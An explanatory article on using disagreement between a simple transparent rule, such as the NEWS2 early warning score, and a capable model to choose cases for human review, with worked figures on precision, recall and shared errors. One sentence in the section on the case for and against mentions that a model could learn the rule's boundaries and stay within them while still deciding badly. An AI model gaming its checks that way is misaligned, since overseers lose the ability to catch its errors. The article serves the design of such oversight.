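# Disagreement between a simple transparent rule and a capable model as a trigger for human review

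## What it means to send disagreements to a person

A disagreement trigger is a policy for choosing which automated decisions a person should check, given that reviewers are few and most of the decisions are fine. An organisation lets a capable but opaque model decide its cases, and also runs a much simpler rule that a nurse or a clerk could work through on paper. When the two differ by more than a set amount, it sends the case to a person. The testing company ETS tried a version of this on essay marks in the early 2000s, US bank regulators recommended something close to it in 2011, and engineers now build it around AI agents.

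### A patient in Wigan

English hospitals use a rule called NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score, to spot patients who are getting worse. A nurse takes a handful of readings, looks up the points for each on a chart and adds them. Here is the chart, the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), applied to an invented patient:

| Reading | Value | Points |
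|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 19 | 0 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 1 |
| Air or extra oxygen | air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 108 | 1 |
| Pulse | 96 | 1 |
| Consciousness | alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 37.4°C | 0 |
| **Total** | | **3** |

A NEWS total of 3 means low risk. The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) sets the threshold for an urgent response at 5, and at 7 the patient may need an emergency team with critical care skills. At 3, the College's *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) has a nurse assess the patient, decide whether to escalate, and repeat the readings at least every four to six hours.

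*A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (Joshi, Wood and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the hospital trust in Wigan, in north-west England, built to run alongside this rule. The model takes in vital signs, blood tests, age, frailty and the trend over the previous 12 hours, and returns a risk score that updates with each new observation. A score of 50 raises an amber alert and 80 a red one. The model is much more transparent than most machine learning, but nobody could compute it at a bedside.

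Their paper follows one real patient through two crises. Before the first, both NEWS2 and the model raised an alarm, and the patient went to intensive care. The model's score then fell. Several days later it climbed again to a sustained red alert, and the patient died within 36 hours. NEWS2 totals stayed below 7 between the two crises and at the time of death.

A trigger that compared "NEWS2 at 7 or more" with "red alert" would have flagged this patient, but the trust had no such trigger. If it had, the case would have gone to a reviewer, perhaps the hospital's critical care outreach team, who would have examined the patient with both scores in view and decided whether to move them to intensive care, change their treatment, or change nothing. The reviewer could not have relied on the red alert alone, because 60% of red alerts were correct in the live test and 39% over a longer period. Nobody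 can know whether a visit would have saved this patient.

NEWS2 can also be high while the model's score is low. Some patients breathe fast all the time, so their NEWS2 total stays high while the model's score settles. A reviewer who answers each of those flags will mostly find a stable patient. But the same disagreement appears when the model misses a decline, and the reviewer can't tell from the two scores alone which has happened. The red alert misses most declines. Its recall in the live test was 14%, compared with 38% for NEWS2 at 7 or more.

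### The vocabulary

A *rule* here is a decision procedure simple enough for a person to work through and audit, such as a points score like NEWS2, a checklist or a short decision tree. *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) sets a useful standard, that people can apply the rules quickly and in their heads, and gives a recipe for making them. The *model* is the more accurate and less transparent system whose decisions the organisation wants to check. The *disagreement trigger* is the policy that compares the two, and a *flagged case* is one that it sends to a person. Any difference can count as a disagreement when the decision is yes or no, but when both systems return numbers, someone has to choose how large the gap must be.

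For a yes-or-no decision there are four possibilities.

| | Rule right | Rule wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | They agree. No flag, and none needed. | They differ. A *false alarm*. |
| **Model wrong** | They differ. The flag has found an error. | They agree. A *shared error*, with no flag. |

A false alarm is thus a flagged case in which the model was right. By that definition, the flag on the Wigan patient would have been a false alarm, which seems wrong because the patient died. Whether the label fits depends on which system determines the response. If the model does, its red alert brings the emergency team anyway and the flag adds nothing, but if NEWS2 does, the flag may be the only thing that brings anyone to the patient.

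Two ratios summarise how well a trigger works. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases in which the model was wrong. *Recall* is the share of the model's errors that the trigger flags. (Hospitals use the same words for alerts and patients, as in the Wigan figures above, where a correct alert is one that a real deterioration follows.)

*Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2017) used one image classifier as the model and a slightly weaker one as the checker, and flagged every picture the two labeled differently. Both were neural networks, so the experiment tested disagreement but not simple rules. The trigger flagged 11,645 of roughly 50,000 pictures, or 23.3%. The model was wrong on 62.4% of the flagged pictures (the precision), and these errors were 57.6% of all the errors it made (the recall). About 4,400 flags were false alarms, and the trigger missed about 5,350 errors because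 both classifiers gave the same wrong label.

When there are many possible labels, two systems can disagree and both be wrong. The published error rates imply that the checker was right on only about 2,500 of the flagged pictures, and that both systems were wrong on about 4,750. So even when a flag is good evidence that the model has erred, it can be poor evidence that the checker's answer is correct.

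When the rule and the model make the same error, they agree, so no one looks at the case. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026), an audit that compared two configurations of language models, uses disagreement to give reviewers a workable queue. It does not treat agreement as enough to close a case, because both configurations can have the same gaps in their sources and the same mistaken beliefs, and it therefore leaves the consequential cases to official sources and specialists. Shared inputs can also lead to shared errors. The Wigan model takes NEWS2 as one of its inputs, and a faulty oxygen reading would mislead both.

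### Three things to do with a flag

The most cautious policy is to hold the decision until a person has reviewed the case. ETS designed its essay check this way. A human reader and a program called e-rater, which scores about ten features of the text, both mark each essay (Monaghan and Bridgeman, 2005, *E-rater as a Quality Control on Human Scores*). If the marks are close, the human's stands. If not, a second human reads the essay, and the two human marks are averaged (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014). Here a person takes the model's usual place and a fairly simple program serves as the check, but disagreement triggers human review in the same way.

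The e-rater check worked rather well. Bridgeman took 5,950 people who had sat the writing test of the GRE, a US graduate admissions exam, twice, and used the marks from one sitting to predict the total from the other. Predictions from a single reader per essay came within half a point 72.9% of the time, and those from two readers 76.6%. One reader with the e-rater check reached 75.5%, which is most of the benefit of a second reader, and needed that reader for only about 15% of essays. But combining e-rater's mark with the single reader's did better than any of these, at 77.7%, with no second reader. If combining the two marks is more accurate on average than sending disagreements to a second reader, a trigger needs some other justification. At ETS, the justification was that people were uncomfortable with a machine's mark counting towards anyone's score.

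Some decisions cannot wait for a reviewer, and others do not matter enough to hold up. An organisation can let these decisions stand and review the disagreements later. The Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois does this with the logs of a chatbot that answers questions about its supercomputers. Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026), in *AskALCF*, use an ordered list of 28 rules to decide why an answer failed, such as a gap in the documentation or a search that missed the right page. An AI agent then investigates and gives its own diagnosis. The two diagnoses differed on 354 of 2,169 answers, or 16.3%. The agent may overturn the rule's diagnosis for seven classes of rule. For the rest, the rule's diagnosis stands and the system records the disagreement for a person to review. Later review helps the case itself only if someone can still reverse the decision, but it can show where the rules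 or the agent repeatedly go wrong.

The remaining option is to fall back on the rule whenever the two differ. Argonne's system partly does this, since the rules' diagnosis stands wherever the agent cannot overturn it. One reason to prefer a rule is that it always gives the same answer for the same inputs, which an AI system may not do. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of AI systems for business software in which AI judges assess only the criteria that no deterministic check can compute. In one of those tests, a judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items.

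Falling back on the rule does not require anyone to be available, but it discards the model's answer in the cases where the model adds something. In Wigan, it would have meant following NEWS2 and making no emergency call. Falling back makes sense when the rule's answer is safe even if wrong, or when the rule directly tests what the model only estimates.

### The case for it, and the obvious worry

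The best argument for using a simple rule as the check is that someone can verify that it was calculated correctly. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives the contrasting example of COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending, which needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all surveys contain a mistake, according to the paper. (With exactly 130 independent entries, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.) At the same error rate, a NEWS2 chart, which has seven entries, has about a 7% chance of containing a mistake, and a colleague can recheck the whole sum in a minute.

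A disagreement trigger also needs nothing from the model except its answer. Fridman and colleagues tried theirs on a Tesla without access to the company's software. They compared Autopilot's steering with that of a separate network and warned the driver when the two diverged. An organisation that buys its model from a vendor often lacks access to the software too. In the photograph experiment, sending the flagged pictures to a person who always chose correctly cut the model's error rate from 25.2% to 10.7%. Sending the same number of randomly chosen pictures would have cut it only to 19.3%.

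The trigger also does not require the model's stated confidence to be reliable. At Argonne, Jiang and colleagues tried accepting the agent's diagnosis only when its stated confidence was 0.8 or higher. On held-out cases, this agreed with experts 67% of the time, compared with 71% for accepting every diagnosis the agent made. The agent's confidence was often highest when it agreed with the rules, which is where a confidence score is least useful. The held-out set had only 45 cases, so the gap is about two cases, but the result does not support the confidence filter.

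Organisations use the model because it beats the rule. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) reports that a machine-learning score ranked a patient who went on to deteriorate above one who did not 89.5% of the time, compared with 83.1% for the original NEWS. If the model is better, many of its departures from the rule, perhaps most, are improvements. A trigger that sends every disagreement to a person uses reviewers' time on these improvements, and a reviewer who trusts the familiar rule may undo them.

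In 2011, bank regulators issued guidance, which the deposit insurer FDIC also published, telling banks to compare a model's output with a benchmark and investigate discrepancies. They added that a discrepancy need not mean the model is wrong, because the benchmark is only another prediction, and that a close match can give false comfort. However, the regulators had strong benchmarks in mind, including models more accurate than the one in daily use but too slow to run every day. A points score is a much weaker benchmark. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 text in April and keeps benchmarking as one option. It leaves out generative and agentic AI, and its definition of a model excludes rule-based processes with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so it covers neither an AI agent nor a plain checklist used to check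 one.

The trigger is useful only when the rule is less accurate than the model overall but still right in a fair number of the cases where the model is wrong. Simple rules are sometimes as accurate as the model, and then an organisation might as well drop the model and use the rule. *Simple rules for complex decisions* reports that its rules for judges matched a black-box model trained on all the available data. If the rule is far less accurate, nearly every disagreement is the rule's mistake.

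Among 98 expert-labelled answers at Argonne, the agent alone was right in ten and the rules alone in seven. The agent did better than the rules where the rules had inferred a cause from missing evidence, and worse where the rules had positive evidence. Seventeen cases are too few to generalise from, but they suggest that which of the two is more likely to be right depends on which part of the rule the model has contradicted.

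Whether a disagreement trigger is a good use of reviewers' time therefore depends on the particular rule, model and people. It matters how often the model is wrong in flagged cases, which of its errors the rule shares and so fails to flag, and how much false alarms reduce the time and attention reviewers have for other cases. Fridman and colleagues assumed a reviewer who is always right, but real reviewers make mistakes, so it also matters who settles the flagged cases and how well. A model, or an owner who would prefer fewer questions, may also learn where the rule's boundaries are and stay within them while still making bad decisions.

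## Choosing the rule and measuring how far the model departs from it

The choice of rule determines much of what the trigger can detect. The rule has to make mistakes on different cases from the model, and whether it does depends more on where it came from than on its form.

### Kinds of rule

NEWS2, the points score from the Wigan example, sorts each reading into a band, and only the band counts. It can therefore treat very similar patients differently. On the Royal College of Physicians chart, these two invented patients differ by one unit on four readings:

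| Reading | Patient A | Points | Patient B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 20 | 0 | 21 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% | 0 | 95% | 1 |
| Air or extra oxygen | air | 0 | air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 111 | 0 | 110 | 1 |
| Pulse | 90 | 0 | 91 | 1 |
| Consciousness | alert | 0 | alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 37.0°C | 0 | 37.0°C | 0 |
| **Total** | | **0** | | **5** |

Patient B's total meets the threshold for an urgent response, although few doctors would see any difference between the two patients. Jumps this large must be rare, but smaller ones happen whenever a reading sits at the edge of a band. By contrast, systolic pressures of 111 and 219 both score 0.

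NEWS2 also needs a judgement that software can't make from the readings alone. Some patients, usually with chronic lung disease, should have an oxygen saturation of 88–92%. The Royal College of Physicians (2017) provides a separate oxygen scale for them, which a clinician has to select. A saturation of 90% scores 3 points on the ordinary scale and none on the separate one, so a trigger that always used the ordinary scale would keep flagging these patients for readings that are normal for them.

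Lenders use *scorecards*, which give an applicant points for things like income and past repayments, and approve anyone above a cut-off. They usually fit the points to past loans, but the exact weights matter less than one might expect. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that it is often enough to pick the right facts, know whether each raises or lowers the prediction, put them on a common scale and add them with equal weights. Such sums often predicted nearly as well as fitted weights, and better than experts' own judgement. Equal weights also suit a checking rule because they aren't fitted to the records, so they can't reflect the records' peculiarities.

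A *fast-and-frugal tree* is a sequence of questions, each of which can lead directly to a decision. *Combining white box models, black box machines and human interventions* (Gadzinski and Castello, 2022) gives a two-question example for loans. The lender first checks whether the applicant has held their current job for more than five years, and refuses the loan if not. The lender then checks whether the applicant has ever defaulted, and refuses if so and lends if not.

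A *rule list* is a series of if–then statements, usually learned from data by an algorithm, in which the first statement that fits a case decides it (*Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models*, 2020). Each statement can combine several conditions. For example, a list for reading mammograms in *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy* (Frost, Lipton and colleagues, 2024) begins by calling a mass benign if it is round and has a sharply defined margin.

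Points scores are good at catching several small problems at once. A patient can reach a NEWS total of 12 without any reading extreme enough to score 3, and a tree that tested each reading only for an extreme value would miss that patient. But a tree gives the reviewer one reason to check, such as an earlier default, while a total of 12 can be reached in several ways.

### Repairing a loan tree with neural networks

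If the simple rule is too crude, an organisation can use a complex model to improve it. Gadzinski and Castello did this with 4,445 short-term loans in the UK, 71% of which were repaid. They began with a fast-and-frugal tree of five questions. The first was whether the applicant had spent more than five years in their current job, and if so, the tree's decision was to lend. Of the 404 such applicants in the test data, 354 repaid.

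They then trained ten neural networks on the same five facts and plotted how the predicted chance of default changed with each fact and each pair of facts. The plots showed combined effects that the tree had left out because it used one fact at a time. Among applicants with five years in their job, those who had never defaulted before were about half as likely to default as those who had. A fixed job lowered the chance of default only if the applicant also had savings.

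A person then chose which of these patterns to build into the tree. One repaired version only swapped the questions about home ownership and employment. Another also checked for earlier defaults among people with five to ten years in their job, and required savings before lending to someone on the basis of a fixed job. Both versions raised accuracy from 72.6% to 76.6%, though the gain just misses the usual standard for statistical significance (the p-value is 5.3%). The networks reached 78.8% when they had all 13 available facts, and plain logistic regression did slightly better, at 79.1%.

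But the repaired trees were more accurate because they lent to more people. The original tree refused 63.5% of the borrowers who went on to default, and the two repaired trees refused 36.4% and 41.9%. Lending to everybody would have been 71% accurate. Out of 1,000 applicants with the same share of defaulters, the better of the repaired trees would lend to about 100 more good borrowers than the original and about 60 more defaulters. If a default costs the lender more than about 1.6 times what a good loan earns, the repair loses money.

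The repaired tree might well be a worse check on a lending model than the original. It refuses fewer of the loans that are about to go bad, which are the ones where the lender would most want the rule to differ from the model.

The researchers had built the original tree to weigh the two kinds of mistake equally, but had trained the networks without that requirement. When they retrained the networks with it, the results supported the tree's original order of questions. So part of the apparent flaw in the tree came from a difference in goals. A disagreement trigger can have the same problem. A rule built to avoid defaults will often disagree with a model built to maximise accuracy, even when neither has made a mistake by its own standard.

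### Where the rule came from

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) contains a well-known warning about where a rule comes from. It describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks predicted deaths most accurately. Another method learned readable rules from the patient records, and one of them was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

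Asthmatics with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked very well. But a hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to admit would send home people who badly needed treatment. Logistic regression also learned the pattern from the records, and the researchers inferred that the neural networks had too, though they couldn't look inside to confirm it. They chose the simpler logistic regression because they worried about what else the networks might have learned. A modern, readable model that Caruana and colleagues later fitted to 14,199 patients learned the same pattern.

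If the hospital had used the learned rule to check the network, both would have rated asthmatics as low risk, so their asthma would not have triggered a review. A rule drawn from medical knowledge would have treated asthma as raising the risk, and so would have disagreed with the network. The researchers could have made such a rule by changing the sign of the asthma weight in the logistic regression.

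However, those flags would look like false alarms in past records, because most of the asthmatics survived. An analyst who scored the trigger against those outcomes would conclude that the rule was wrong about asthma and might well remove the asthma points. The analyst would need to know about the intensive care to see why the rule should keep them.

A learned rule doesn't copy every such mistake. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the researchers now believe the 1990s network also treated chest pain and heart disease as lowering risk. Nobody noticed because the learned rules included neither. A simple rule can include only a few patterns, so it may share a model's largest mistakes of this kind and differ from it on smaller ones.

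Basing a rule on expert knowledge makes it more independent of the model, but the rule still needs testing. A committee developed NEWS2 by reviewing other hospitals' scores and an analysis of patient data, then adjusting the points based on clinical opinion. In a test on 198,755 sets of readings, the score was better than 33 others at identifying patients who would have a cardiac arrest, enter intensive care unexpectedly or die within 24 hours. But the original score also had a poor trigger, based on clinical opinion, that treated any single extreme reading as seriously as a total of 5. The Royal College of Physicians downgraded this trigger after an analysis of patient records showed that escalating on single readings would increase the workload by 40% and detect only 3% more bad outcomes.

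The least independent rule is one learned from the model itself. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, take a group of equally accurate models, correct conflicts between their predictions, and condense the result into a single readable model. Such a model is an attractive replacement for an opaque system but would be a poor check on it, because the more closely it copies the system, the less often the two disagree. Gadzinski and Castello's repaired trees have a mild form of this problem.

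### When both read the same bad data

Even a rule with an independent origin can't catch an error in data that it shares with the model. *Machine Learning Models Versus the National Early Warning Score System* (Lashen, St John and colleagues, 2023) compared the original NEWS with several models at a hospital in Abu Dhabi, using the same seven readings for all of them. If nobody had recorded a patient's level of consciousness, the researchers entered "alert". In the test data, staff had recorded it for 78,316 of 95,755 sets of readings, so both the rule and the models received "alert" for the other 18%. If one of those patients was in fact unresponsive, NEWS was 3 points too low and the models' input lacked the same warning sign.

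Shared data can also cause many false alarms if the rule and the model treat the same entry differently. In the pneumonia records, 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0, which meant that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. A model trained on these records learns that 0 is harmless. But NEWS2 gives 3 points for any pulse of 40 or below, so running it on the raw records would give these patients the score for a dangerously slow heart.

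Both problems call for checking the data before comparing the rule with the model. Missing values need their own code, and a case that lacks an important reading may deserve human review even if the rule and the model agree. If the stakes justify it, the rule can use data from a separate source, such as new readings taken by a nurse.

### Comparing the two answers

The rule and the model must predict the same thing over the same period. NEWS2 is meant to predict deterioration within about a day. If the model predicts death within a month, the two will differ on many patients for whom both are right.

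The simplest comparison is between labels, such as approve and refuse. It needs no common scale, but it treats a model that narrowly favours approval the same as one that is nearly certain. Risk bands keep a little more information. The NEWS2 thresholds of 5 and 7 divide its scores into three bands, and an organisation can divide the model's scores into three as well. It might then flag a patient only when one system rates the risk as low and the other rates it as high.

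Comparing numbers keeps the most information, but the numbers have to mean the same thing. Lashen and colleagues divided each NEWS total by 20, the maximum, to get a figure between 0 and 1. This was harmless for their purpose, which was to test how well the score ranked patients, because dividing by 20 doesn't change the order. It doesn't turn the score into a probability, though. The Royal College of Physicians reports what happened to 2,003 patients with sepsis, grouped by their first NEWS total in the emergency department:

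| NEWS total | Total divided by 20 | Died within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0–0.20 | 5.5% |
| 5–6 | 0.25–0.30 | 11.3% |
| 7–8 | 0.35–0.40 | 13.3% |
| 9–20 | 0.45–1.00 | 27.6% |

If a model gives a patient with sepsis and a total of 7 a 13% chance of dying within 30 days, dividing the total by 20 gives 0.35, an apparent gap of 22 percentage points. The gap disappears when the observed death rate is used instead. The table also shows that a disagreement between neighbouring bands can be minor. Totals of 5–6 and 7–8 require different levels of response, but their death rates differ by only two percentage points.

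The model's risk estimates need the same treatment, which statisticians call calibration. Of the recent cases that the model gave a risk of about 10%, roughly one in ten should have had the outcome. If two in ten did, the organisation should correct the model's estimates before comparing them with anything. It should use cases that neither the rule nor the model was fitted to, since both will look better than they are on the data used to fit them.

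The measure should record whether the model's risk estimate is above or below the rule's, as well as the size of the gap. If the model's estimate is far below the rule's, the danger is a missed emergency or a bad loan. If it is far above, the danger is a needless alarm or an unfair refusal. These mistakes are rarely equally harmful, so each direction can have its own threshold. Lenders already separate the two directions when they study swap sets, the applicants whom one scoring model would approve and another would refuse. If nine in ten departures are in the same direction, the most likely explanation is poor calibration or a difference in goals, and reviewing individual cases won't fix either.

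The size of the gap that triggers a review should depend first on how many cases people can review. A team that can review 30 of 1,000 cases a day could set the threshold at the gap that only 3% of past cases exceeded. It should then check what reviewers find in the flagged cases with the smallest gaps. The average across all reviews can look good even when some of them add nothing, as with the single-reading trigger that NEWS2 dropped.

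A practical test for trivial splits, like the one between patients A and B, is to change each reading by about as much as an ordinary measurement error and run the rule again. For patient B, one breath fewer per minute brings the total down to 3, and any one of the other three small changes brings it down to 4, so a disagreement that depends on the total reaching 5 is fragile. If the patient were breathing 28 times a minute, no plausible miscount would remove the points for breathing rate. The same test works on the model. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines *local discrepancy* as how often a group of similar models contradicts the original prediction on slightly altered copies of a case. Fragile disagreements can go to the back of the queue, but deleting them would be a mistake because someone has to check now and then that they are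 harmless.

When a language model writes its decisions in prose, it can be unclear whether it disagrees with the rule. If the model writes that it would lean towards approving a loan, subject to proof of income, and the rule refuses the loan, whether that counts as a disagreement depends on how someone codes the sentence. It is safer to require the model to finish with one label from a fixed list that includes "conditional" and "cannot decide", and to send any answer that doesn't fit the list to a person. If a second program extracts the label from the text, it shouldn't be given the rule's answer, and people should check a sample of its labels by hand. It also helps to ask the model the same question several times, since some of its disagreements with the rule will disappear on a second attempt.

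### How much disagreement is chance

Some disagreement would remain even if the organisation replaced the rule with a second version of its own model. Models of nearly equal accuracy can give conflicting answers on many individual cases, which researchers call *predictive multiplicity*. Researchers first studied this in yes-or-no predictions, and *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends the idea to predicted probabilities.

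Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured disagreement among comparable models on medical images, including X-rays, CT scans and breast ultrasounds. For each combination of dataset and network design, they trained 50 models that differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. In their main experiments, only two of the 1,000 models differed significantly from the best in their group in statistical tests. Yet the share of images on which the 50 models did not all agree, and where the prediction could therefore depend on the starting values, ranged from 1.2% for one network on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds.

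There are several ways to measure this for a single case. Suppose an organisation retrains its model five times, and the copies predict risks of 42%, 46%, 48%, 55% and 61% for one case. The model in use predicts 47%, and the cut-off is 50%. Two of the five copies fall on the opposite side of the cut-off from the model in use, so the *discrepancy*, as *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* defines it, is 0.4. Six of the ten pairs of copies fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, so the *pairwise disagreement* is 0.6. The *prediction range*, from lowest to highest, is 19 percentage points.

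If five copies of the model, trained from different random starts, disagree with one another on a case, a conflict between the rule and the model is weak evidence of a real problem, because a different random start might have produced the rule's answer. The case may still deserve human review, since the model's answer is close to arbitrary. If all five copies agree with one another but not with the rule, chance probably doesn't explain the difference. Either the rule is wrong or every copy learned the same mistake from the training data.

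Lockfisch and colleagues found images that all 50 models got wrong in the same way, and comparing more copies would never have exposed these errors. The pneumonia networks would presumably also have agreed with one another about asthma, however many the researchers had trained. A rule from outside the data might expose such shared errors, which is a reason to use one instead of a second network.

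Lockfisch and colleagues also cite a result that gives a rough baseline. When models are well calibrated as a group, two separately trained copies disagree about as often as each one is wrong. Two copies of a model with a 10% error rate would differ on about 10% of cases, and on yes-or-no decisions they would share about half their errors. An organisation whose rule differs from such a model on 12% of cases shouldn't conclude much from that overall rate.

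Multiplicity also means an update to the model can change which cases the trigger flags, even if accuracy stays the same. When Lockfisch and colleagues switched to a larger network on X-rays, average accuracy went from 83.0% to 82.8%, but the level of agreement among the 50 copies changed on 13.4% of the images. Companies call this *churn*, and *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that it can disrupt systems built around the earlier model. A disagreement trigger is one of those systems, so its threshold needs retesting after every update.

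### Letting the rule decide some cases

Researchers have also combined rules and models without comparing their answers. In a *hybrid*, the rule decides the cases it covers and the model decides the rest. Wang and Lin (2021), in *Hybrid Predictive Models*, built one to predict from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It had two rules, one of which predicted a lower income for anyone aged 41 or under who worked less than 40 hours a week, had no capital gains and was not married to a civilian. Together the rules decided 71.6% of cases, and the whole system was 85.0% accurate, compared with 85.6% for the model alone.

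Frost and colleagues got a similar result on mammograms. Their algorithm builds the list one statement at a time, choosing the statement with the fewest mistakes per case covered, and stops when the list covers enough cases. Three statements covered 63% of the test cases, and accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the neural network's. In *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, Ferry and Laberge (2023) say that hybrids can be more accurate than the model alone, because sending some cases to a simple rule can stop the system from fitting noise. They distinguish hybrids that add a rule to a finished model from those that learn the rule first and then train the model to handle the remaining cases.

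A hybrid is meant to make more decisions explainable, and it needs no reviewers, but nobody sees the disagreements. Both of Wang and Lin's census rules predict a low income, so the hybrid predicts a low income for everyone they cover, even when the model would have predicted a high one. The drop in accuracy from 85.6% to 85.0% amounts to about 60 of the roughly 9,800 test cases, so the model would have been right in about 60 more of the disputed cases than the rules were. A disagreement trigger would have sent all the disputed cases to a person.

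*Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* falls between the two designs because it shows the user both a rule's prediction and the model's and lets them choose. But the user has to choose in every case, including those where the predictions match.

A trigger can still use the hybrid's best feature, a rule that gives no answer on cases it handles badly. NEWS2 produces a total even for patients it suits poorly, and a trigger built on it compares every total with the model's output. A rule list that covers only the cases where it has done well on past data would produce fewer flags, and each flag would be stronger evidence against the model. The trigger would miss the model's errors on cases the list doesn't cover, so the organisation would need another way to find them.

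## How often a disagreement means the model is wrong

When the rule and the model disagree, the chance that the model is wrong depends on how often each errs and how often they err on the same cases. Even a reasonably good rule can produce mostly false alarms, and if the two share enough errors, the trigger can be worse than choosing cases at random.

### The arithmetic for yes-or-no decisions

Let *m* be the share of all cases that the model gets wrong, *r* the share that the rule gets wrong, and *c* the share that both get wrong. If there are only two possible answers, two wrong answers must match, so every case in *c* is a shared error and raises no flag. The trigger flags the cases in which exactly one of the two is wrong. Those are the model's unshared errors, *m* − *c*, plus the rule's unshared errors, *r* − *c*. Therefore:

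- share of cases flagged: *D* = *m* + *r* − 2*c*
- precision: (*m* − *c*) / *D*
- recall: (*m* − *c*) / *m*, which equals 1 − *c*/*m*

Suppose that, over 10,000 decisions, a model is wrong on 5% and a rule is wrong on 15%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the rule is wrong 15% of the time whether or not the model is. The model makes 500 errors. The rule shares 75 of them (15%), and the trigger flags the other 425. The rule is also wrong on 1,425 cases that the model gets right, which are false alarms. Reviewers therefore receive 1,850 cases, and the model is wrong in 23% of them.

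The trigger finds 4.6 times as many of the model's errors as a random draw of 1,850 cases, which would contain about 93. But a reviewer who assumes that a flag means the model is wrong will be mistaken more than three times out of four.

### What happens as the model improves

Suppose the organisation keeps the rule but replaces the model with one that is wrong only 1% of the time. The new model makes 100 errors. The rule makes the same error in 15 of those cases, so the trigger flags the other 85. The total number of flags hardly falls, because most of them came from the rule's mistakes and the rule hasn't changed.

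| Model's error rate | Flags | Model errors found | Precision | Errors found, relative to a random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,850 | 425 | 23% | 4.6 times |
| 1% | 1,570 | 85 | 5.4% | 5.4 times |
| 0.1% | 1,507 | 8.5 | 0.6% | 5.6 times |

Reviewers read about four flagged cases for each error they find when the model is wrong 5% of the time, 18 when it is wrong 1% of the time and 177 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. Yet the trigger's advantage over random selection grows slightly as the model's error rate, *m*, falls. That advantage is precision divided by *m*. For independent errors it equals (1 − *r*) / (*m* + *r* − 2*mr*), where *r* is the rule's error rate. As *m* approaches zero, the advantage approaches (1 − *r*) / *r*, or about 5.7 for a rule that is wrong 15% of the time.

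An organisation can truthfully say that its trigger is over five times better than chance while its reviewers complain that almost every flag wastes their time. Which matters more depends on how much an error costs compared with a review. If an error costs 1,000 times as much as a review, 177 reviews per error are well worth doing.

Reducing the rule's error rate from 15% to 5% raises the limit from 5.7 to 19. Paired with the model that is wrong 1% of the time, the more accurate rule produces 590 flags, and the model is wrong in 16% of them. This assumes that the errors are still independent, which becomes less plausible as the rule's accuracy approaches the model's.

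### What happens when errors overlap

In another case, the model is still wrong 5% of the time and the rule 15% of the time, but they share more of their errors.

| Shared errors | Flags | Model errors found | Precision | Recall | Cases on which they agree | Model's error rate when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 (independent) | 1,850 | 425 | 23% | 85% | 81.5% | 0.9% |
| 300 | 1,400 | 200 | 14% | 40% | 86% | 3.5% |
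| 450 | 1,100 | 50 | 4.5% | 10% | 89% | 5.1% |

Neither system becomes less accurate from one row to the next. With 450 shared errors, precision is 4.5%, below the 5% that a random draw would give. Reviewers would find slightly more model errors by checking the cases where the two systems agree instead of the flagged ones.

The rule agrees with the model more often as the trigger gets worse. A manager who tracks the agreement rate would see it rise from 81.5% to 89% and might well mistake this for an improvement.

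In general, the trigger beats a random draw only if the rule contradicts the model more often when the model is wrong than when it is right. In symbols, (*m* − *c*) / *m* must be greater than (*r* − *c*) / (1 − *m*). If the model is wrong less than half the time, this is the same as:

*c* < *m*(1 − *m* − *r*) / (1 − 2*m*)

In the example, the rule can share at most 444 of the model's 500 errors before the trigger loses its advantage over random selection. This limit falls as the rule gets worse. For a rule that is wrong 30% of the time, it is 361. For a coin toss, which is wrong half the time, the limit is 250. A coin toss shares about that many of the model's errors, so using it to flag cases is no better than drawing them at random.

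A less accurate rule can be the better choice if its errors are more independent of the model's. Suppose the model makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases. One rule is wrong 15% of the time and shares 300 of those errors, so disagreement catches 40% of them (recall). Another rule is wrong 25% of the time, but independently of the model, so it shares only 125 errors and disagreement catches 75%. The share of flagged cases where the model is wrong (precision) is almost the same, at 14.3% for the first rule and 13.6% for the second. However, the second rule sends reviewers 2,750 cases instead of 1,400, which may be more than a team can review.

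### Why errors overlap even without a common cause

The previous section described rules and models that learned the same mistake from the same records. Errors also overlap because some cases are harder than others.

Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 cases are hard. The model makes 400 of its 500 errors on the hard cases, and the rule makes 1,000 of its 1,500 errors there. Within the hard cases and within the easy ones, the errors are independent. The rule is wrong on half of the hard cases, so it shares about 200 of the model's 400 errors on them. It shares about six more on the easy cases. They therefore share about 206 errors, compared with 75 if errors were independent across all cases, and recall drops from 85% to 59%, even though the rule and the model have no data or designer in common.

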